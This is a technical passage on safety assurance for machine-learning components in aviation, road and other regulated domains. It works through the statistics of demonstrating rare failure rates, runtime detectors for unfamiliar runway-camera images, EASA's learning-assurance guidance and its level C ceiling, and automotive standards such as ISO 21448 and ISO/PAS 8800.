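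The encounters also have to be independent. At ten images per second, an 80-second approach produces 800 images, so 19 approaches to closed runways would supply more than 15,000 images but only 19 encounters. With no misses, those encounters would support a claim that the miss rate is at most about 15 per cent.

Shadow-mode flights avoid having to choose the images, because the aircraft meets surprises as often as they occur in normal operation. But the flights sample only the airports, seasons and equipment of the recording period. If airports later install a new kind of runway light, it won't appear in the old recordings.

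### What testing alone can support

The problem of proving very low failure rates is older than learned components. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs that give either a right or a wrong answer to each input. The failures look random because the inputs arrive unpredictably. If a program processes *K* inputs per hour and fails on each with probability *p*, its chance of failing within *t* hours is

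$$1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx Ktp.$$

To have a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a program that runs ten times a second can fail on only about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

Fixing faults during the test doesn't shorten it enough to be practical. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first correction to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

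Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a program acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. This calculation assumes a supply of representative inputs. Testers of a detector for unfamiliar runway images don't have one, so they can't rely on the exception, even though such an image appears only once every 1,000 flight hours.

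Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. Analysts who multiply the miss rates of a detector and a second sensor have the same problem. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

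Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

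If an observer starts with no strong belief about a system's reliability and sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the odds that it will run another 1,000 without one are even. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must first see a billion such hours. Someone who starts out strongly believing that the system is reliable needs less testing, but then most of their final confidence comes from that belief.

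A good development record supplies only part of the evidence needed. If a company has used the same method on eight projects and all eight met their reliability targets, the same kind of calculation gives a 90 per cent chance that the ninth will. That is useful support for a modest claim, but it leaves a one in ten chance that the new system misses its target.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit on the failure rate anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Faster computers had since made simulated testing much cheaper, but engineers then had to worry more about whether they could trust the simulator and its judgements of which outputs were correct. For the runway camera, they would have to show that the detector responds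 to simulated glare as it would to real glare.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before testing starts. Few assessors can justify that much detail, and when failures are very rare, the result depends heavily on it. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with them.

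In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor starts with confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*. The assessor wants to show that the rate is below a less demanding limit *p*. After *n* trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

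In this worst case, a good system barely meets the goal and a bad one barely exceeds the limit, so telling them apart by testing takes the longest.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and the developers' goal is a car 100 times safer. The table shows how many miles the car must drive without a fatality to give 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The last column uses the same formula for the runway detector, with a goal of 2 misses in a million.

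| Confidence in the goal before testing | Miles for the car | Encounters for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| None used (rule of three) | 275 million | 15,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | 3,800 |
| 10% | 476 million | 26,000 |

The saving therefore depends on whether the assessor can justify the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on a fairly simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify conventionally. This would suit a monitor that compares the camera with GPS. Similar grounds are much harder to find for a learned detector that must recognise anything unfamiliar.

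A failure during the test greatly increases the mileage needed. To support a fatality rate of 4.12 per billion miles after one death, the assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles. An ordinary Bayesian who initially treats all failure rates as equally likely needs less than a third of that. The conservative figure is higher because its calculation allows that a car that met its goal might be almost perfect, which makes a single death strong evidence that this car did not meet it.

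Salako and Muhammad extend the method to monitors that can fail either by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when they should. They found that recording failures without their type can lead to overconfidence, even if the assessor tries to use the log cautiously. In one of their cases, a single failure of a known type reduces confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. This happens because the assessor has allowed for the possibility that a good monitor almost never fails in that way. Confidence can recover if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure beforehand. Engineers testing a runway detector should therefore record missed detections and needless abstentions separately.

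These calculations assume that trials are independent and that neither the system nor its conditions change. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that doubts about independence eventually undermine confidence even when no failures occur. A few isolated failures can increase confidence, because they are some evidence that failures don't come in clusters.

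A change of location can cancel the benefit of earlier testing. Suppose the car has driven the required 69 million miles in one city and the company wants to use it in another. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car must drive about 19 million more miles there. At 80 per cent, it must drive about 170 million, more than in the first city, because the assessor no longer has direct confidence that the car meets its goal. The same question would arise if a runway camera were moved to airports in a new region.

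Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that a single failure rate is rarely adequate for a learned component because its performance depends heavily on conditions. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, collect evidence for each, and combine the estimates according to how often each situation occurs. This prevents thousands of clear-day successes from hiding a lack of evidence about rain at night, but it can't reveal a lack of evidence about a situation that nobody listed.

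### Combining tests with detection in service

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to combine test results with checks that run in service. Its example is a component that recognises stop signs in Germany. The component may miss a sign without warning at most 0.2 per cent of the time, and the target is 99.99 per cent confidence that it stays within this limit.

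Let *f* be the highest failure rate consistent with the tests, and *d* the share of those failures that a runtime check catches. Let *o* be the probability that the component is working outside its intended scope, and *g* the share of such cases that another check catches. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. The probability of an undetected dangerous failure is then at most

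$$f(1-o)(1-d) + o(1-g).$$

They simplify the first term slightly, which makes no difference to the rounded results below. Each row adds one consideration to those above it.

| Consideration added | Highest failure rate the tests may show |
|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.20% |
| The component is out of scope 0.05% of the time | 0.15% |
| A runtime check catches 30% of failures | 0.21% |
| GPS detects most use outside Germany | 0.25% |
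| 0.1% of the test images have wrong labels | 0.15% |

In the example, the runtime check caught 85 of about 200 failures, or 42 per cent, but such a small sample supports a claim of only 30 per cent at the required confidence. In the last row, Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a dangerous failure, which removes as much of the allowance as GPS and the runtime check together added.

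Better results inside the scope can't reduce the second term, *o*(1 − *g*). Engineers can measure the effect of a GPS check on this term by estimating how often vehicles cross the border and how reliably GPS detects each crossing. Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify a value of *g* for more advanced detectors, because nobody has a representative set of out-of-scope inputs. Engineers can still measure such a detector's false alarms and compare it with others on chosen datasets. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence but leaving them out of the calculation.

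This would be severe for the runway camera. If unfamiliar inputs count as out of scope, the network is assumed to fail on all of them, which means one failure every 1,000 hours. With no credit for the detector, that rate is 10,000 times the limit for hazardous failures. Even if simple checks caught 99 per cent of the failures in half the cases and none in the other half, the rate would still be about 5,000 times the limit.

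A separate position sensor is easier to credit, because its performance doesn't depend on recognising strange images. Engineers can use ordinary flights to measure how often it would fail to detect a 20-metre error in the camera's position estimate. They can use that rate for unfamiliar images too, provided whatever causes the camera's error doesn't also affect the sensor.

### What a generalisation bound promises

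A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can be on new inputs than on the data engineers used to measure it. Suppose they test a finished network on *n* independent images that played no part in its development. If *R̂* is the error rate in the test and *R* is the true rate for images from the same distribution, a standard bound gives

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

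with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For 10,000 images and a *δ* of 5 per cent, the extra term is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 in 10,000 would take about 37 million images. The rule of three is a tighter bound for the special case of no errors, which is why it needs only 15,000. Engineers can also derive bounds from the training data, but these need an allowance for the network's flexibility and are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

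Both rates in the formula refer to the same distribution. Suppose the images in service come from a different one, and let *v* be the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of images. The error rate in service can be higher than the rate on the test distribution by as much as *v*. If 1 per cent of the images in service are of a kind that never occurs in the test distribution, *v* is at least 1 per cent, however many test images the engineers used.

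Cima and colleagues therefore say that performance guarantees require checking that the inputs fit the distribution identified during development. The network's bound depends on that check, so the bound can't also be evidence that the check works.

### Ten decisions a second

Engineers could make the detector stricter to reduce missed detections, but small error rates add up when it checks every image. If it wrongly rejects one familiar image in 1,000, the chance of at least one needless rejection during an 800-image approach is

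$$1-0.999^{800} \approx 55\%.$$

A detector that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of images, a rate common in benchmarks, would reject on average 40 of the 800 images in an approach. If the system abstained each time, pilots would soon stop relying on it. To limit needless abstentions to one approach in 1,000, the detector could wrongly reject only about one image in 800,000.

Engineers can instead have the system abstain only after five rejections in a row. At ten images per second this takes half a second, during which an airliner travels about 36 metres. The table shows the effect for a detector that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of familiar images and misses 5 per cent of unfamiliar ones, assuming the unfamiliar sight stays in view for four seconds.

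| | Errors independent from image to image | Errors last for the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| Needless abstention, acting on every rejection | Almost every approach | 1 approach in 20 |
| Needless abstention, after five rejections in a row | About 1 approach in 4,000 | 1 approach in 20 |
| Missed detection, after five rejections in a row | Almost never | 1 encounter in 20 |

Filtering works extremely well in the middle column and makes no difference in the last. The last column is closer to what happens with a smear on the lens or a second runway.

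Real errors will usually fall between these extremes, and engineers can use recorded approaches to find out where. Suppose the detector rejects 5 per cent of familiar images overall, but 90 per cent of those that come straight after a rejection. Its rejections then come in runs that average ten images, with about four runs per approach. Roughly two thirds of the runs last at least five images, so the filter would still allow two or three needless abstentions on a typical approach. To find out how long missed detections last, engineers would need recordings of the unfamiliar sights.

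## Aviation rules for learned components

No one will fly a runway camera for 15 million hours to measure how often its detector misses something, so a regulator has to decide what other evidence to accept and how much may depend on a learned component in the meantime. EASA set out its approach in Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, and has since proposed formal rules. An industry committee is writing a standard on the same subject.

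### Why tracing stops at the network

Conventional software assurance relies heavily on tracing. Engineers break down what the aircraft has to do into smaller and smaller requirements until a programmer can turn each one into code, and they record which lines carry out which requirement. If the autopilot must never use a runway position more than a fifth of a second old, a reviewer can find the line that checks the position's age. If there is no such line, a function is missing. The reviewer can also work backwards from the code to find lines that match no requirement and so may do something nobody asked for.

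A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, examined whether this approach suits machine learning. Its first report was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). It later summarised its concerns in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on its draft standard. Existing standards assume that people designed the software for other people to read, and that its source code traces to requirements. In machine learning, training produces the low-level design, which engineers can't directly trace to what the aircraft needs.

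If a network must not mistake a taxiway for a runway, engineers can link this requirement to taxiway images in the training set and to tests on other taxiway images, but no single one of the network's millions of parameters makes it reject taxiways. Engineers can trace the code that multiplies those parameters, but the same code would also run a network trained to recognize something else.

In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves. Writing better requirements would help only a little, because engineers use neural networks largely for tasks they can't fully specify, such as recognizing any runway from every angle and in every light.

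### Learning assurance

EASA proposes learning assurance for the parts of a design that come from training. This is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The component must reach a specified level of performance, do nearly as well on inputs not used in training (generalisation) and keep working when conditions vary (robustness). The system around it still needs conventional, requirements-based assurance. EASA drew on its joint projects with Daedalean, including the one by Cima and colleagues, when it drafted its first guidance.

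Much of the checking moves from the code to the data. Developers have to show that the data are correct, complete and representative. Labelling some closed runways as "runway" is an error in the learning process, much as confusing feet with metres is an error in a program. Developers may use an AI tool to label the images. Qualification is a formal check that a tool is fit for its purpose. According to EASA's 2026 paper, the labelling tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, developers should qualify it to a level that suits the risk.

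Developers measure performance twice, first on the trained network and then on the version that will run on the aircraft. The two can perform differently, for example because the aircraft's processor stores numbers with fewer digits. EASA draws the process as a W instead of the V that usually represents conventional development.

The design domain does part of what requirements do for conventional software. Nobody can trace a requirement through a network to an output, so the assurance argument has to rely on samples. Developers declare the conditions the domain covers, collect data that represent them, and measure performance on separate data from the same conditions. If the results are good enough, they infer that performance will be good enough across the rest of the domain.

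This inference can fail if the declared domain omits a relevant condition. Dario and colleagues didn't mention camera noise in their written domain, so their training data could have covered that domain fully without preparing the network for noise.

### From an error rate to a failure probability

Safety analysts assign no probability to errors in conventional software. EASA departs from this practice for learned components because they make some errors even when developed properly. Under objective SA-01 of Issue 02, applicants must assess the safety of every system that contains machine learning and address any issues specific to machine learning. If the assessment needs numbers, applicants must take them from the component's measured performance.

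EASA gives a nine-step example of how to do this. Applicants first describe the network's inputs and outputs, and what the conventional software before and after it does. They then list the failure modes and choose a performance measure that relates to the danger. For a runway camera, the share of images in which the aircraft's estimated sideways position is wrong by more than 10 metres would be a better measure than the overlap between the predicted and true outlines of the runway, because a slightly loose outline may do no harm.

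The next steps turn that share into a probability. Applicants use a generalisation bound to estimate how much higher the error rate could be on new inputs from the same domain, and add this generalisation gap as a margin. They then work out how the software after the network changes the result. The table uses invented figures to apply these steps to wrong runway guidance with no warning. It assumes 10,000 test images from separate approaches, errors that last for the whole approach, and one landing per flight. The landing counts as one hour under the FAA's rule for failures that matter in only one phase of flight.

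| Step | Figure used | Wrong guidance with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the error rate | 20 of 10,000 images | 0.2% |
| Add the generalisation gap | 1.2 percentage points | 1.4% |
| Check the shape of the runway | Catches 95% of errors | 0.07%, or 7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| Compare with the radio beams | Catches 99% of the rest | 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |

With the shape check alone, the system's estimated failure rate is 70 times the limit for a major failure condition. Adding the comparison with the radio beams brings the rate just under the limit. Most of the estimate comes from the gap, but collecting more images wouldn't be enough, because with only the shape check the rate would still be ten times the limit even if there were no gap. When the margin is too large, EASA suggests constraining the learning process to get a stronger bound or changing the system, for instance its architecture.

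Both checks work by withholding the position, so they also create a second failure mode, lost guidance. EASA notes that later processing usually improves performance or reduces the effect of the network's failures, but applicants also have to count the losses of guidance. Suppose the checks wrongly reject the camera's position on one approach in 50. In the landing example, losing guidance at 1,000 feet is classified as minor, so applicants don't have to calculate a rate. Losing it at 30 feet is classified as major, and one in 50 would be 2,000 times the limit.

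EASA warns that the bounds hold for "almost all data sets" and only on average over all inputs. In its eighth step, applicants have to study the cases with unusually large errors, which partly makes up for the averaging. Suppose 1,000 of the test images show dusk and account for 15 of the 20 dangerous errors. The error rate is then 1.5 per cent at dusk and about 0.06 per cent at other times. The applicant could add a safeguard for dusk or remove it from the design domain.

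In the last step, applicants turn the results of the earlier steps into safety requirements. For the runway camera, they might require that the system not use the camera when the sun is below a certain height, and that the comparison with the radio beams catch at least 99 per cent of the errors that reach it.

EASA expected to refine this part of the guidance using a research project, whose final report it announced in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The project assessed methods for checking that data are representative and that a network generalises and is robust.

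### Inputs outside the domain

The failure probability applies only while inputs stay inside the learned component's design domain. EASA distinguishes this domain from the operational domain of the whole system. For example, a landing system's operational domain might include fog because radio beams work in fog, even though the camera's design domain excludes it.

EASA expects applicants to need some combination of three measures. The first is monitoring to detect inputs outside the design domain or the operational domain. The second keeps the component behaving as intended when an input is outside the design domain, and the third keeps the system safe when an input is outside the operational domain.

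EASA therefore wants the component or the system around it to take over the network's job and give an output that keeps the operation safe, not just withhold the position. In fog, the landing system could switch off the camera and continue on the radio beams, which is a planned degradation. If the aircraft is also outside the system's operational domain, the system can't do its job. EASA then expects the system to alert the crew, who need a procedure to follow, such as climbing away.

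The monitoring can be fairly simple if the input is a few numbers, such as altitude, speed and angle. For images, EASA suggests an out-of-distribution discriminator, which compares an input with the training distribution. But the training distribution and the declared domain have different boundaries, so an applicant would need explicit checks on position and angle as well as the discriminator.

EASA treats unfamiliar inputs inside the domain mainly as a matter of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as a lack of training images with two runways or an incompletely defined domain. EASA leaves this to learning assurance, since adding suitable data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or wrong labels. More data won't remove it, so applicants should minimise it as far as practicable, assess its effect on the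 system and allow for it conservatively.

This relies mainly on finding the gaps before the aircraft enters service. The nine-step example has no step for estimating how often a monitor misses inputs outside the domain, so applicants cannot use it to convert a detector's benchmark score into a failure probability.

EASA expects applicants to keep monitoring the system in service. They must decide which data to record, then set targets, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that their assumptions still hold. For the runway camera, they could record every abstention and investigate if the number doubled in three months. They might find that several airports had installed a new kind of runway light. To find missed detections, they would also have to record disagreements with another sensor.

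EASA allows extra safeguards, such as a backup, to make up for learning assurance or explainability objectives that an applicant can only partly meet, but not for gaps in the safety assessment itself.

### A ceiling at level C

EASA doesn't yet accept this evidence for the most critical uses. It will initially accept a network that learns from labelled data (supervised learning) only if nothing in the network's "AI/ML constituent" needs level A or B, so C is the highest level available. EASA set this limit because there is little experience of using the guidance in service, and because it doesn't yet have an accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives for the highest levels.

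A constituent contains one or more networks and the conventional software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. Applicants can use ARP4754 to set the level of the constituent, but they can't lower the level of a part inside it. Different constituents in the same system can have different levels. On a literal reading, a conventional runway check that needs level A must be outside the network's constituent, because otherwise the constituent would contain a level A part.

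If a network learns from unlabelled data (unsupervised learning), the highest level is D. EASA considers some of the methods for such networks even less mature, including those for calculating generalisation bounds.

The lower ceiling for unsupervised learning could affect detectors more than the networks they monitor. An autoencoder learns to rebuild images without labels, so it would presumably count as unsupervised and could protect only against minor failure conditions. EASA suggests using an out-of-distribution discriminator to check images, but its own ceiling would prevent many such detectors from protecting against more serious failures. The monitor by Vardal and colleagues learns from images labelled with the sign reader's accuracy, so that type could reach level C. A distance score that uses the features of a supervised network is harder to classify.

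The automatic landing needs level A at 30 feet, so Issue 02 rules out a learned detector for it, however well the detector does in tests. A supervised detector is still possible if the pilots land by hand from 200 feet and level C is enough.

EASA also sorts systems into AI levels, which are separate from assurance levels. A level 1 system helps a person who makes the decisions. A level 2 system can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. A camera that shows the pilot where the runway is would be at level 1, and a system that decides whether to continue a landing or climb away would be at level 2. EASA bases the level on the most a system can do, so the level doesn't drop when the system falls back to a simpler mode.

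### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety and to provide a framework that other areas of aviation could adopt later. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) quotes EASA as wanting to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

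The proposal sets high-level, technology-neutral requirements and doesn't amend the rules for each sector, according to the regulatory team at the training company CAE in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. If so, it doesn't change how an aircraft maker assigns severity classes or calculates probability limits. EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, but had not issued it when Ryan (2026) reported on EASA's plans on 10 September in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

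EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also explores level 3 systems, whose human user may be elsewhere or not involved at all. An aircraft that lands without a pilot would be level 3. EASA's conference paper in September still described Issue 03 as a proposal, so Issue 02 was still the latest completed version.

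The new issue may offer a route to a lower assurance level. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the issue's opening chapters, describes a proposal called net safety benefit. According to the post, applicants who showed that an AI system made operations safer overall could have its required assurance level reduced by one. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions and could not take the level below a set minimum.

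Such a rule would credit a system for the accidents it prevents, which a severity class leaves out. For the runway camera, if wrong guidance were classed as hazardous, a reduction from B to C could bring a learned detector within the ceiling in Issue 02. But the blog post is a secondhand account of a proposal. EASA accepts in its conference paper that some AI applications have a demonstrable safety benefit, but it doesn't mention a lower assurance level in return, and it insists that introducing AI can't lower safety expectations. An applicant therefore shouldn't design a system around this reduction.

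### An industry standard still in draft

SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing the development standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* describes the development process that was to form the standard's core. SAE's number for the standard was then AS6983.

Analysts first carry out the usual functional hazard assessment. As in DO-178C, the severity of a failure's effect on safety then determines which objectives developers must meet and what records they must produce. According to the 2025 presentation, developers can't use the draft if the learned part needs a level above C. The draft covers only supervised networks that stop learning before they enter service, so an autoencoder used as a detector would probably be outside its scope.

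The draft and EASA's concept paper set the same maximum assurance level for aircraft, but not for air traffic systems. Air traffic systems use software assurance levels from 1 to 4, with 1 the strictest. EASA initially excludes levels 1 and 2, whereas the draft allows level 2. A company could therefore follow the draft for a level 2 air traffic system that EASA would not yet accept.

The committee treats a finished network as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. It also describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and accepted errors. The two statements are compatible if "correct" means that the network meets its threshold. Such a network could still put the runway in the wrong place on one approach in 1,000, so the safety assessment has to show that the rest of the system can cope with that error.

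The committee originally aimed to publish in June 2026. After a first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, the committee planned a second for March 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with publication now planned for 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027. After publication, regulators will still have to recognise the standard, as the FAA did with ARP4754, before it becomes an accepted way to comply.

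The FAA has been less prescriptive than EASA. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles, such as introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses, and treating systems that have finished learning differently from those that keep learning in service. The roadmap doesn't give applicants detailed objectives like those in Issue 02. The FAA hosted the August 2025 meeting where the committee presented its draft, but that doesn't commit it to accepting the standard or its ceiling. An American applicant would have to agree on an approach with the FAA for each project.

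EASA also works project by project for now. It describes Issue 02 as usable but not definitive guidance. It can bring the paper into a project through a certification review item, a document that deals with a particular subject in one certification. Meeting every objective in the paper gives an applicant a good basis for discussion but does not guarantee approval.

### What an applicant could claim today

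Suppose a company wants EASA to approve a camera system that helps pilots find the runway. The system withholds its position estimate when an image looks unusual, and the pilots land by hand from 200 feet. The table shows the highest assurance level each part could have under Issue 02, assuming the conventional parts are separate from the constituent that contains the network.

| Part | Highest level | What the company could claim |
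|---|---|---|
| Runway network | C | A measured error rate inside the design domain, with a margin |
| Detector that learned from labelled images | C | A measured catch rate for the kinds of image in its data |
| Autoencoder used as a detector | D | Extra protection, with no reduction in the failure probability |
| Conventional checks on position, angle and runway shape | A | That they apply the specified limits correctly |
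| Radio guidance and the switch to it | A | That guidance continues when the camera's position disappears |

The company could claim that dangerous errors inside the declared domain are rare enough for a major failure condition, provided the network, conventional checks and radio beams together support the calculation. It could also claim that when the system abstains, the crew gets a clear warning and has a working alternative. It couldn't claim that the detector catches any particular share of all unfamiliar images.

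The level the detector needs then depends on whether EASA agrees with Daedalean and the FAA that wrong guidance is only major. If it is hazardous, and only the detector prevents a strange image from causing it, the detector needs level B, which Issue 02 doesn't allow for a learned detector. Daedalean would then have to rely on a conventional check at level B, such as a comparison with the radio beams.

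With that comparison, the camera could help with automatic landing. The autopilot would follow the camera only while it agreed with the radio beams. As in the earlier example, a level C camera would need an independent radio receiver and a comparison, both at level A, which keeps the network within EASA's ceiling. The system doesn't have to detect unfamiliar images, because a wrong position from the camera will disagree with the radio beams. But the autopilot loses its guidance whenever the camera is wrong, and the camera can't guide it at all at a runway without radio beams.

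## Road, industrial, rail and medical rules

EASA's ceiling at level C applies only to aviation. Designers of cars, factory machines, trains and medical devices follow other rules but face the same three questions: whether a failure on an unfamiliar input gets a severity class, whether the learned component gets an assurance level, and whether abstention counts as a failure or a protection. Outsiders can't easily check the answers because the bodies that write most of these standards sell the text instead of making it free to read.

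### Road: one missed pedestrian, two standards

If a car doesn't brake because its camera network fails to report a pedestrian, the steps its developers should have taken depend on why the network failed.

| Why the network missed the pedestrian | Standard | What developers have to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A memory chip flipped a bit | ISO 26262 | An ASIL, with a target for random hardware faults |
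| A programmer swapped two colour channels | ISO 26262 | An ASIL |
| The pedestrian was carrying a wardrobe and looked like nobody in the training data | ISO 21448 | An acceptance criterion, with no ASIL |

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, caused by hardware faults or development errors, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from inadequate performance. In aviation, all three causes would lead to the same failure condition and so to the same severity class. Under the road standards, a failure on an unfamiliar input is not assigned an ASIL, even if it injures a pedestrian as badly as a malfunction would.

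Under ISO 21448, developers still rate severity and controllability much as they would for an ASIL, but they use the ratings only to set aside hazards that injure nobody or that people can generally control. They analyse every other hazard further, whether it is likely to cause a broken wrist or a death.

The division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is hard to apply to training data. If the people who labelled the images marked wheelchair users as "other", they made a development mistake, which points to ISO 26262. But the resulting network isn't good enough at recognising wheelchair users, which points to ISO 21448. A team that wants to avoid the work of ASIL D has a reason to classify the problem under ISO 21448, so it makes sense for an assessor to ask for the evidence that both standards require.

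### A number in place of a level

Under ISO 21448, developers choose an acceptance criterion for how much risk is reasonable. They then derive a validation target for how much evidence would show that the system meets the criterion.

One principle for setting a safety target, known by its French initials GAMAB, is that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. For driving, the baseline is the American fatality rate given earlier, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at an average of 30 miles per hour. Another principle, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and allows any one technical system to add up to a twentieth of that. For someone who spends 300 hours a year in a car, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The two figures are only loosely comparable, since the first counts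 everyone killed and the second is the risk to one person, but the choice of principle can change the target by a factor of ten.

The next step converts a limit on harm into a limit on behaviour. If *A<sub>H</sub>* is the acceptable rate of harm, the acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour is

$$R_{HB} = \frac{A_H}{P_{E|HB}\; P_{C|E}\; P_{S|C}}.$$

The three probabilities are the chance that the car is in a dangerous situation when the behaviour occurs, the chance that nobody then prevents an accident, and the chance that the accident does the harm in question.

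Suppose the acceptable rate of severe injury from a car braking hard for no reason is 10⁻⁸ per hour. If another vehicle is close behind one time in ten, its driver fails to avoid a collision one time in ten, and one collision in ten causes a severe injury, the car may brake needlessly at most once in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, the developers need 300,000 hours of driving without needless braking to show with 95 per cent confidence that the car meets this limit.

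Unlike the ASIL exposure rating, this calculation accounts for situations that trigger the behaviour, because its exposure figure is conditional on the behaviour. If the car mostly brakes at shadows under city bridges, where another vehicle is close behind half the time, the permitted rate falls to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the target rises to 1.5 million hours.

Developers don't have to list the shadows, bridges or anything else that might trigger the braking, but their test driving must include such surprises about as often as ordinary driving does. Tests of detectors have the same sampling problem. The target also covers only how the finished car behaves. Unlike an assurance level, it doesn't specify how rigorously developers must choose training images or check their work.

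Abstention is one remedy under ISO 21448. Developers can restrict a function to conditions it can handle or have it return control to the driver. They must then look for hazards the remedy creates, such as handing control to a driver who is asleep. A programming mistake that stops the handover from starting is a malfunction, so the handover function can have an ASIL. A detector meant to catch unfamiliar images can therefore have an ASIL for failures caused by bugs but only a statistical target for its failures on those images.

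### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. The specification covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies", systematic errors or random hardware errors in the vehicle's AI elements. It also covers interactions with AI outside the vehicle that could affect the vehicle's safety, such as a remote service that notifies cars of junctions that have lost power.

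In the wheelchair example, this lets a team address the wrong labels, the network's resulting weakness and any processor faults in one safety argument, without first deciding which standard covers the problem. According to ISO's summary of the draft, the framework covers safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, architectural measures, testing and the evidence for the final argument. A detector with a fallback would be one of the architectural measures.

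ISO says the document supports a safety assurance claim "for the absence of unreasonable risk", which is the language of ISO 21448. ISO's public description mentions no new scale of levels for AI elements. According to that description, the document covers the principles of well-understood classes of machine learning but not the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. A developer is unlikely to find a figure there for how many images of pedestrians with furniture are enough.

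The full text costs 227 Swiss francs. The document is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement among ISO's members than an international standard does.

### Leaving the design domain under the UN rules

ISO standards, unlike vehicle regulations, are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

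*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that countries have to write the global technical regulation into their own law, whereas countries that apply the parallel UN Regulation No. 185 would recognise each other's approvals. Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object by the end of January 2027.

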